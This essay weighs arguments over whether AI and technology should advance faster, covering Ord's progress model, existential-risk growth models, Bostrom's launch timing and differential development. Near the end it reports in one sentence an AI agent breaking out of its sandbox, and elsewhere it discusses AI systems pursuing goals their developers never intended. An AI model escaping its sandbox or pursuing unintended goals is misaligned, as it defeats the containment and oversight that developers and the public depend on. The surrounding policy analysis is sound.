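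Faster invention does not always bring faster improvement either. UNICEF finds that child mortality fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015, a rate that would halve it in about 17 years. Since 2015 it has fallen by 1.5% a year, which would take about 46 years to halve it. Technology kept advancing after 2015, and AI advanced faster than ever. On current trends, UNICEF expects 27.3 million children under five to die by 2030. If every country had the average death rates of rich countries, 9.9 million would. The difference of 17.4 million is roughly how many deaths existing medicine could prevent, given the money and organisation to deliver it.

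Governments can also destroy gains when no technology has failed. World life expectancy fell by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, according to StatisticsTimes, mostly because of the famine in China. The Chinese government had forced farmers into communes and taken their grain. The record that advocates of speed rely on therefore reflects particular institutions as well as technology. To apply it to AI, advocates need to argue that today's institutions will handle AI at least as well as past institutions handled earlier technologies. To apply it to faster AI, they also need to argue that today's institutions can do this in less time.

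Another problem is that only survivors can compile the record. If a hundred planets invented nuclear weapons and forty destroyed themselves, historians on the other sixty would all write that no invention had ever wiped out their civilisation. They would write the same if only four planets had been destroyed. So humanity's survival is weak evidence that the risk from technology was small. Philosophers disagree about how weak, since a survivor can reasonably think that survival is more common where risks are low. Smaller disasters and near misses raise this problem much less, because they leave plenty of witnesses. Historians can therefore learn more about the danger of nuclear war from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis than from the fact that no nuclear war has happened.

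The Consilience Project adds that earlier civilisations rose and then lost much of what they knew. The Antikythera mechanism, a device with more than thirty bronze gears, could predict eclipses over two thousand years ago, and people built nothing similar for about another fifteen hundred years. A Roman engineer could have made the inductive argument in good faith before much of this knowledge was lost.

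### Synthetic fertiliser

The air is full of the nitrogen plants need, but most plants can't use it in that form. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work in a factory. Farmers could then restore worn-out soil without depending on manure or guano. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that almost two-fifths of the people alive today would not exist without the Haber-Bosch process. That is about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people.

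The damage is also large. Rain washes surplus nitrogen into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae decay, they use up the oxygen in the water, and fish suffocate. Microbes in the soil turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. The Project's list of harms also includes toxic metals in soil, heavier use of pesticides, less varied diets, crops with fewer minerals, and obesity. The Project admits that the causal connection is closer for some items than others. The connection is loose for obesity, which also depends on what food companies make from the crops.

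As with leaded petrol, whether fertiliser was good depends on what we compare it with. If the alternative is today's population with no synthetic nitrogen, billions of people would go hungry, and none of the damage from fertiliser comes close to that. But if Haber and Bosch had failed and nobody else had succeeded, most of those people would never have been born. Someone who thinks additional good lives make the world better will still see an enormous gain. But someone who cares only about how well people live, however many there are, has to weigh more reliable harvests against poisoned rivers and a warmer climate, and the answer is less obvious.

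Another alternative was to use the same invention more carefully. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers put on their fields, so spreading it more precisely could have kept most of the food and prevented much of the pollution. Compared with that, what happened was worse than necessary, even if it was far better than having no fertiliser.

Fertiliser could be among the best inventions ever made and still have come too early, so the argument about speed should compare it with the same invention at a later date. Bosch's factory opened a year before the First World War. When the British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate its army needed for explosives, Germany used synthetic ammonia instead. Without it, Germany would probably have run short of munitions. Most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1945, so a ten-year delay might have shortened the war with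 a fairly small loss of food. Historians can't be sure, because wartime demand also helped the industry to grow.

Delaying other inventions would have been terrible. Covid vaccines, for example, would have saved far fewer people if they had arrived ten years later. The record contains cases of both kinds, so even if technology has been good overall, developing it faster would not necessarily have done more good.

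### Electricity in 1880

A prediction from history also depends on which past cases AI resembles. Campaigners for a pause often describe themselves as friends of technology who make one exception for AI. Some of their opponents reply that this is like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later technologies needed it, from refrigerators for vaccines to computers. In simple economic models, AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow ten times as fast or more. If so, AI would soon account for most inventions and most gains in living standards, and stopping it would be close to stopping technology altogether.

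If the models are right, this is a strong point about what would be lost by pausing, but a much weaker one about the danger a pause is meant to avert. Early electricity electrocuted workers and burned down buildings, but nobody had good reason to fear that it would kill everyone. Each accident was local, so cities and insurers could learn from it and write wiring rules while the industry kept growing. *The old AI*, a 2022 draft by two writers who say they have no background in history, observes that electricity and AI both have harmless and risky uses. That is a reason to regulate only the risky uses, as long as the danger comes from how people use AI and not from the system itself.

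The forecast of tenfold growth also undermines the appeal to history. No past technology had such an effect within a few years, and the more AI's effects exceed those of past technologies, the less we can infer about AI from them.

Some opponents of a pause answer that earlier technologies also destroyed ways of life. Farming brought large-scale war, slavery and the disappearance of whole hunter-gatherer cultures, yet most people today are glad that it spread. Most hunter-gatherers, however, never chose to take up farming. Farmers outnumbered and displaced them, and the people who now approve of the result are largely the farmers' descendants. By the standards of those who disappeared, the spread of farming was regress. If AI is like farming, people today are in the position of the hunter-gatherers. Some who make the comparison accept this because they think the lives of future AIs would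 matter too. That is a value judgment, which figures on child mortality can't support or refute.

People who think AI has no precedent usually argue, as Elmore and De Simone do, that earlier tools had no goals of their own. AI developers train systems to reach goals without telling them how, so a system may learn to pursue something its developers never intended. Earlier tools also could not improve themselves. Thompson (2026) gives the example of cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into more advanced machines.

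"No precedent" is slightly too strong, since people have created powerful organisations that pursued aims of their own. England chartered the East India Company to trade, and it came to rule much of India with a private army until the British government took over in 1858. The comparison is imperfect, because the company consisted of people, whom a government could dismiss or put on trial. If nothing in history resembles AI, optimists and pessimists both have to rely on evidence about AI systems themselves, since a lack of precedent doesn't make AI harmful.

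### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that past technology is a good guide to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the slower process in which people and firms adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

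Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, as a "normal technology", to repeat the failings of earlier technologies, such as inequality, so they are not claiming that it will be good. Leaded petrol was a normal technology too. But the word "normal" can reassure people much as "progress" does. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, contrasts the phrase with the title of the pair's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, and sees at least a change of rhetoric.

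They have since added an explicit condition to their main claim. In 2025 O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would be no exception to the patterns of the past. But in a lecture the next July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will measure, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research. They still expect human institutions to limit the speed of social change more than AI's capabilities do.

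The more likely a discontinuity is, the more the condition weakens the argument from history. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an "intelligence explosion" that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance of one before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil, who was more sceptical, put it at around 20%. Even Erdil's estimate implies roughly a one in five chance that history will stop being a good guide within about two years.

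Kapoor and colleagues asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That counts against an imminent intelligence explosion, though the agents could improve quickly. How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people are taking up today's AI tools in the most normal way imaginable. If that is right, earlier technologies are a sensible guide to how soon hospitals and offices will change their habits. But we can't infer much from them about whether AI will become able to do all intellectual work, because electricity and television offered no obvious way of doing that.

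If AI does remain a normal technology, faster progress in the laboratory may bring its benefits forward only a little. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight of trials, using AI to cut discovery to one year would get it to patients after nine years instead of twelve. Halving that remaining year of discovery would save only six more months, whereas cutting the trials by a quarter would save two years.

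So the argument for speed is weak whether or not AI is a normal technology. If it is, faster growth in its capabilities does limited good until institutions catch up, and if it isn't, past technology gives little reason to expect benefits. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would rather find out how regulators could test drugs faster, which would help patients even without stronger AI models.

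## If life keeps improving, is it better for every advance to come sooner?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that whether an earlier advance is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of human history. Ord calls himself an advocate for progress, but in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he identifies this as a gap in the seemingly sound argument that, if technology keeps making life better, every advance should come as soon as possible so that more people live to enjoy it.

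### A year ahead

Ord imagines moving the whole of civilisation forward by a year. People in 2030 would have the science, wealth, laws and morals that they would otherwise have had in 2031, and everyone after them would stay a year ahead. Let q(t) be the quality of life t years from now, and let humanity's history end after T years. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

> V = ∫ q(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

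After an advance of a years, people at time t have the quality of life q(t + a). Nobody lives through the first a years of the old curve. If the end date is fixed, because an asteroid will strike or the sun will burn out, people get a extra years at the far end of the curve instead:

> Change = ∫ q(t) dt from T to T + a, minus ∫ q(t) dt from 0 to a

But the end may move too. Perhaps people will sooner or later invent a weapon that destroys them, and will now invent it a years earlier. Then nothing replaces the years they skipped:

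> Change = −∫ q(t) dt from 0 to a

This is a loss as long as q is positive, however fast life is improving.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let q = 1 + 0.01t, so that life is worth 1 unit a year now and 2 units a year when history ends after a century. An advance of one year then has these effects:

> Fixed end: 2.005 − 1.005 = +1.0
>
> End comes a year sooner: 0 − 1.005 ≈ −1.0
>
> End comes half a year sooner: 1.001 − 1.005 ≈ 0

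The second case is a net loss even though life is better in every year that remains. Each of those 99 years is better by 0.01, which adds 0.99, but the hundredth year, worth almost 2, no longer happens. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord shows that if the end of history is fixed, making every advance come a years sooner changes total value by roughly a × (q(T) − q(0)), where q(0) is how good life is now and q(T) is how good it will be at the end. The change doesn't depend on what happens in between, and it depends on how long history lasts only if a longer history reaches greater heights. Ord also considers a permanent speed-up, in which people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. In the example, this adds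 about 0.5 if the end is fixed and loses about 1.5 if the end comes correspondingly sooner.

The model requires value that people can add up over time, though the value need not be happiness. It leaves out rights and duties, and it assumes that life today is good on balance. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human life would make q(0) negative, and would therefore prefer to skip a year of life as it is now.

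### What the record and the definition leave open

Ord doesn't argue that advancing progress is bad. He lists some plausible endings that would come at the same time regardless, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, and others that might come sooner if everything else did, such as a nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decay into bureaucracy. We can't tell from the historical record which kind to expect, because child mortality would have fallen just as it did whether or not the same inventions were also bringing the end closer.

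An advocate could reply that an advance which shortens history isn't progress. The Forethought essay accepts that "progress" can refer only to changes that make things better, which makes progress good by definition. But this definition doesn't show that the more specific things advocates usually want, such as more money for research or faster economic growth, are progress. A minister deciding whether to double a science budget would still need to know whether the extra discoveries would shorten history.

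The model also does not bear on the claim that progress is better than stagnation, because it compares an advance with the same advance a little later. Someone can think people should protect progress from collapse and still doubt that they should speed it up.

### Betting on the better ending

If nobody knows which ending to expect, we can weigh each one by its probability. Let p be the chance that the end date is fixed. A year's advance always costs a year at today's quality, and with probability p it brings a year at the final quality:

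> Expected change ≈ p × q(T) − q(0)

If life at the end is twice as good as now, the advance is worth making when p is above 50%. If it is ten times as good, p only needs to be above 10%.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* uses this kind of reasoning to favour speed. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably badly governed, confined to one planet and short-lived, while civilisations that last until an outside event ends them are likely to be wiser and more widely spread. Because these longer-lasting civilisations contain most of the value, the paper concludes that people should act as if they live in one.

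The argument helps only if those civilisations also have a much better final year. In Ord's model, a long history doesn't by itself make an advance more valuable, so a civilisation can contain enormous value and still gain little from being a year ahead. The essay also admits that self-destruction may be far more likely than a fixed end. If it is 15 times as likely, p is 1/16, and life at the end would have to be more than 16 times as good as it is now.

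### Counting later years for less

Economists often discount the future, which means giving later benefits less weight. This can reverse Ord's result. In the example where the end comes a year sooner, a discount rate of 3% a year has this effect:

> Better life in the 99 remaining years: +0.99 becomes +0.32
>
> Loss of the hundredth year: −1.995 becomes −0.10
>
> Total: −1.0 becomes +0.2

The advance now looks good, even though people's lives are exactly as they were before. It looks good because the people who lose the hundredth year live so far in the future that their loss counts for a twentieth of its size.

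Ord accepts some reasons for discounting. A pound is worth less to richer people, so economists are right to discount money. Uncertainty about the future is another reason, but he would model the chance of extinction directly, since people's choices affect it. He rejects discounting based only on a preference for good things to come sooner. People may have this preference about their own lives, but experiments suggest that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations. Without a better reason for discounting, he thinks, the case for speed amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", as the Forethought essay puts it. Someone who thinks we owe more to people close to us in time can reject this conclusion, but they would then be defending speed as good for us, not as good overall.

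### Can faster growth postpone the end?

In the cases so far, humanity's end has stayed at the same date or come sooner. Technology might also delay it, for example by deflecting asteroids, but natural threats are small. The fossil record and the survival of other mammals suggest that nature's chance of ending humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year. In the example, where the whole future is worth 150 units, gaining complete protection from natural threats a year earlier would add less than 150 / 870,000 ≈ 0.0002 units. In a future lasting many millions of years, the same protection could be worth more than the year that people skip. But the benefit would be canceled if the advance also raised the risk from human inventions by little more than one in a million, and Ord thinks that progress has been adding larger dangers than it removes.

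The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can also reduce the danger from inventions. In an earlier article, Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, wrote that "it is growth that leads to safety". The formal model comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. It starts with state risk, the danger of spending time at a given level of technology. The world runs a risk of nuclear war in every year that it has nuclear weapons and no reliable way to prevent their use. If later technology will make the world safe, people who get there sooner spend fewer years in danger. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through is:

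> 30 dangerous years: e^(−0.30) ≈ 74%
>
> 15 dangerous years: e^(−0.15) ≈ 86%

If later technology never makes the world safe enough, catastrophe is certain in this model however fast technology advances, so speeding it up doesn't make catastrophe more likely.

The same model gives a reason not to stop technological progress permanently. At a steady risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

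Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect safety in the end. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more of their income for protection. Risk then rises while a society is fairly poor and falls once it is rich, which the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have drawn for pollution. In one simulation, risk today is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Suddenly leaping ahead by ten years of progress raises the yearly risk by about a fifth at first, so people at the time would think the leap had been a mistake. But it raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. This modest gain depends on numbers that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to make the illustration clear.

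Ord and the two growth theorists differ mainly about what happens to the danger when people skip a year. In Ord's second case, the danger comes sooner along with everything else, whereas with state risk, people avoid the danger of the year they skip. Ord agrees that an advance that let people avoid danger in this way could again be good.

The right assumption depends on the technology. Some risk comes from taking a new step, such as first testing an unfamiliar weapon, rather than from living with existing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If people will make thirty inventions that each carry a 1% risk of extinction, they have a 74% chance of surviving whether they take thirty years or fifteen. Going faster can be worse if inventions are more dangerous when many arrive together, because nobody has time to learn from one before the next.

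A revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay about the revision, draws a bolder lesson: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the essay also quotes the revision as saying that transition risk can make the safest rate finite, which means that growing faster than that rate adds danger.

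The 2024 paper also assumes that a planner sets safety policy well, and acknowledges that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse its result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) identifies a lack of coordination as one such failure, which could stop the risk from falling however rich people become. Companies racing to build AI could fail to coordinate because each would bear the cost of its own caution but share the benefit with everyone else. In the 2024 paper's model, growth makes people safer largely because they regulate dangerous technology more strictly as they get richer, so the paper is not an argument against regulation.

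### People who would die waiting

Ord's sum treats a good year as equally valuable whoever lives it. But a woman of 85 who has two years to live needs a cure within those two years, and she gains nothing from an extra good year for someone in the distant future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who refuses to play is safe. People today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He supposes that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or cure ageing and keep death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 years on average,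 so launching it immediately increases life expectancy if:

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom gives a formula for how long a wait maximises life expectancy. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

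| Fall in risk per year of safety work | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a delay and very fast research soon removes most of it. In the second row, people launch while there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies. Another year of research would lower that risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have lived to receive the cure.

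This version of the model probably overstates the harm of short waits. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year so that people live another 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. That rate would rise as today's population aged, but for the first few years, waiting would lead to perhaps a third as many deaths as the model implies.

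Bostrom favours moving quickly only until AI is capable enough, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers will probably learn most once they can study the finished system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as by pushing the work into secret military projects or by becoming permanent.

Discounting has a different effect here than in Ord's model. If people care less about distant years, they should wait longer, because the centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying at the launch counts almost in full. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, discounting can again be a reason to launch sooner, because delay postpones the better life.

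The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would also tend to choose an earlier date. Some people might put their relatives' interests first, in which case a grandmother could want a later launch and her grandson an earlier one.

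The conclusion depends most of all on leaving out people who don't yet exist. In an earlier paper, from 2003, Bostrom also counted future generations and found that even a very long delay could be worth it if it made extinction less likely. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it left out important factors needed to judge the best date overall. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, also worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65, so not everyone alive today thinks speed is in their own interest.

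Someone who counts only people now alive has reason to accept a risk of extinction that Bostrom's earlier standard would rule out. More research on AI could show how large the risk is, but it couldn't settle whether future generations should count.

### When only AI moves ahead

Ord's model and the main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner both concern an advance in everything at once, but faster work on AI moves some fields ahead of others. AI systems might move five years ahead of schedule while the courts, treaties and safety tests that deal with them move ahead by one. Ord treats such uneven advancement as a different kind of intervention, which he calls "differential progress".

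Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which an uneven advance is disastrous. Technology raises the yearly risk, while safety measures reduce it on a schedule of their own:

> Yearly risk = technology level / (1 + t)²

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the yearly risks add up to 2, and the chance of lasting survival is e^(−2) ≈ 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the yearly risks add up without limit, and catastrophe becomes certain. In this example, faster technology eliminates the 14% chance of lasting survival because safety measures don't speed up with it.

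*AI acceleration* uses the two economists' model to suggest that faster AI may be safer. That conclusion also assumes that protection against AI will speed up along with AI. It might, since AI can help with safety research and a richer society can pay for more of it. But the main result assumes that technology advances evenly, so it can't show that faster AI would lead to an even advance.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI more directly. A leading company divides its computing power among its customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. If the company slows down, it spends more months exposed to the danger of operating its current model and still faces all the danger of moving to a stronger one. Delay without safety research therefore only adds risk, but delay helps when the company uses the time to learn how to make its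 models safer.

Gan works through a scenario with figures from the AI Futures Project, in which 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. To meet the risk limit, safety research would have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. At the estimated rate of learning, that would take about 17 months even if the AI company put all its computing power into safety, and the company has 30 months in total. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy could meet both limits. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the regulator would have to commit to the limits before knowing whether the company could meet them.

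## Can some advances be slowed without losing the others?

Car makers in the 1920s could have prevented engine knock with ethanol instead of lead. Anyone who judges capabilities one by one will often find a similar choice. The practical question is then which advances to favour and which to hold back, because deciding only how fast technology should go would not settle which fuel to use.

### The order of inventions

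In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He thought that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail because somebody would break it, but that people could still influence how soon each technology arrives.

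The order of inventions can matter even if they all arrive in the end. Suppose researchers will learn to make a deadly new virus in 2030 and a vaccine against it in 2038, leaving people without protection for eight years. If all technology arrived a year earlier, as in Ord's model, the gap would still be eight years. Developing only the vaccine earlier, by 2030, would close the gap, and so would delaying only the virus until 2038.

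Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a political version of the idea in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay responding to Andreessen's manifesto. He called it "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He thinks this would make the world freer as well as safer, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. His examples include Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade.

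Buterin judges technology by more than safety. A worldwide surveillance system might prevent every attack with a home-made virus, and someone who counts only lives might welcome it, but it would concentrate the power that Buterin wants to spread. As a backup to acceleration, he suggested in January 2025 preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, in case AI becomes dangerous before the defences are ready.

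### Steering towards workers

Differential development can also serve aims unrelated to disasters. In *Steering Technological Progress*, a working paper first circulated in 2020, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask how a society should choose between inventions when some raise wages and others replace workers. Companies pick the invention that earns them the most and have no reason to consider its effect on the wages of people they don't employ.

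If a government could tax the winners and pay the losers at no cost, it should let companies choose the invention with the largest total benefit, because that leaves the most to share. But taxes and benefits do have costs. People change their behaviour to avoid tax, for instance. It can then be better to favour an invention with a smaller total that pays workers more to begin with. Some invented figures, in millions of pounds, show how this works:

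| | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Machine B | 50 | 47 | 97 |

Suppose the government wants workers to have £50 million. With machine A, it has to transfer £10 million to them from the owners. If nothing is lost in the transfer, the owners keep £50 million, more than they would get with machine B. But if a third of the money raised is wasted, the government has to take £15 million to deliver £10 million. The owners then keep only £45 million, less than they would get with machine B. Machine B becomes the better choice when more than about 23% of the money raised is wasted.

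Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering technology is most valuable where welfare systems work badly. They also find that as machines make labour less valuable, the case for steering strengthens at first. Beyond some point, however, keeping wages up this way costs too much, and the government does better to allow the machines to be used and share out the proceeds. The model doesn't determine how much workers should have. Someone who thinks a pound is worth the same whoever receives it will always choose machine A.

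### Holding technology back

Steering technology only makes sense if people can influence which technologies arrive. Grace, who objected to the word "progress" in "we can't prevent progress", also listed technologies that people have held back, some for decades.

Several of her cases come from drug regulation. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A small earlier trial had raised fears that a vaccine could cause the disease it was meant to prevent. The case is good evidence that governments can hold a technology back, but it gives little reason to think they choose the right ones.

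In recombinant DNA research, where scientists join genetic material from different organisms, biologists delayed the risky experiments while they developed a safer way to do the useful ones. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. They met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most of the research soon resumed, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

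Human cloning is closer to a complete halt. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. Laws on related research have not stopped everyone. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos that became children, and a court sent him to prison.

Nuclear construction slowed in some countries but not in others. American companies ordered few new reactors after the 1970s, partly because of regulation and partly because of cost, while France built enough to supply most of its electricity.

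Delaying a technology can be useful even if nobody can stop it everywhere forever, which may be all that people mean when they say technology can't be held back. In the example of the virus and the vaccine, an eight-year delay would protect people almost as well as a permanent ban, provided that work on the vaccine continued.

One reply to Grace is that AI presents three difficulties that none of her cases combines. Experts dispute the danger, and there has been no disaster that would convince everyone. Holding AI back would be very expensive. Several countries would also have to agree quickly. Thalidomide did harm that anyone could see, and a country can regulate its own drug trials without a treaty. Human cloning was less expensive to give up, because few companies expected to make a fortune from it.

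This is a good argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban, but it is less convincing against slowing down. Voters often find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up something they already have, and hardly anyone proposes taking away today's models. Disagreement about the danger can also shrink. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and that OpenAI responded in September by temporarily halting training and tests of its strongest models. The company said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that one of the leading competitors could stop, though not that all of them would.

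### Competition as a reason for determinism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more careful case for technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. *On Technological Determinism* (2015) accepts that people and institutions shape particular technologies, but argues that economic and military competition limits their choices in the long run. A society can reject a powerful technology, but its neighbours may adopt it, grow richer or stronger, and eventually conquer that society or frighten it into adopting the technology too.

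Japan's rulers, for example, restricted contact with Europe for more than two centuries and kept out much European technology. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded access to Japanese ports, and within a few decades Japan had railways and a modern navy. Someone studying Japan in 1750 would have seen a society that controlled its technology, but over the longer period from 1600 to 1900 it gave way to competition.

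Dafoe's mechanism helps explain Grace's list. A country that refuses to clone people loses little power or wealth, so it can keep refusing. AI offers both, which suggests that restraint will be harder. Dafoe published the article years before he joined Google DeepMind, one of the companies building advanced AI, though some critics distrust his argument because he works there now. The argument applies while competition continues. Governments would weaken the competitive pressure if they agreed to limit AI and could check on one another. Even without an agreement, people have some choice over the order in which technologies arrive.

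Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks that money drives emerging technologies, but unlike Dafoe he concludes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Dafoe could be right about rivalry between states over a century, and Karpf could be right about companies under one government over the next few years.

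### One system, many abilities

Steering was easier with petrol because lead and ethanol were separate additives, whereas modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a vast body of data. If he is right, a company can't easily slow a model's progress at designing viruses without also slowing its progress at designing vaccines, because both draw on the same training.

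Companies can still be selective at other stages. They can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, refuse some requests, or give defenders a model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. These methods control how a capability is used more than which capabilities are developed, and they fail if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards.

It is also hard to foresee which technology will be dangerous. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, recalls that Bostrom's original essay considered building AGI faster to protect people from self-replicating nanotechnology. Many people who now favour differential development fear AI far more than nanotechnology. Jason Crawford, who debated the subject with her, takes this as an example of how hard it is to predict the future.

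Crawford accepts that people can and should steer technology, and he doesn't reject differential development, but he says he hears more advocacy of it in the abstract than analysis of what to do in particular fields. He thinks that without such analysis the idea "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress". Collier answers with the example of the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who works on security checks for machines that make DNA, monitoring sewage for new viruses, and ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Hardly any of this work is regulation. Crawford himself praises Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation whose engineers began devising safety tests for electrical parts in the late nineteenth century and helped to make fires much rarer.

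Defences like these require less foresight than bans, because many help against more than one threat. Collier recalls that people worried about engineered pandemics wanted to fund research on germicidal light, and that Crawford's movement wanted it because ordinary colds keep people off work. The two groups could support the same research without agreeing about the risk of a pandemic. The overlap is smaller for AI that finds software flaws, since attackers can use it too.

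Regulation could slow safety research along with everything else. Some opponents of regulation conclude that slowing AI is worthwhile only if safety research does not slow at all, but that condition is too strict. Suppose AI's capabilities grow by 10 units a year, safety improves by 4, and the danger begins when capability has grown by 20 units. A rule halves the growth of capability, so the danger begins after four years instead of two. How much safety people have by then depends on what the rule does to safety research:

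> No rule: 2 years × 4 = 8
>
> Safety research slows to 3 a year: 4 years × 3 = 12
>
> Safety research slows to 2 a year: 4 years × 2 = 8
>
> Safety research slows to 1 a year: 4 years × 1 = 4

A rule that slows both safety and capability research helps if it slows safety research by a smaller proportion, and does harm if the reverse is true. A rule that requires heavy paperwork from every laboratory could well be harmful. One that limits the largest training runs and exempts safety work has a better chance of helping, though companies would then have a reason to label as much of their research as possible "safety". Some research could plausibly carry that label and still have commercial value. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

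### Amodei's waiting period

The main proposals of late 2026 differ on what the problem is. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, sees it as capability outrunning safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and added that progress would still seem fast.

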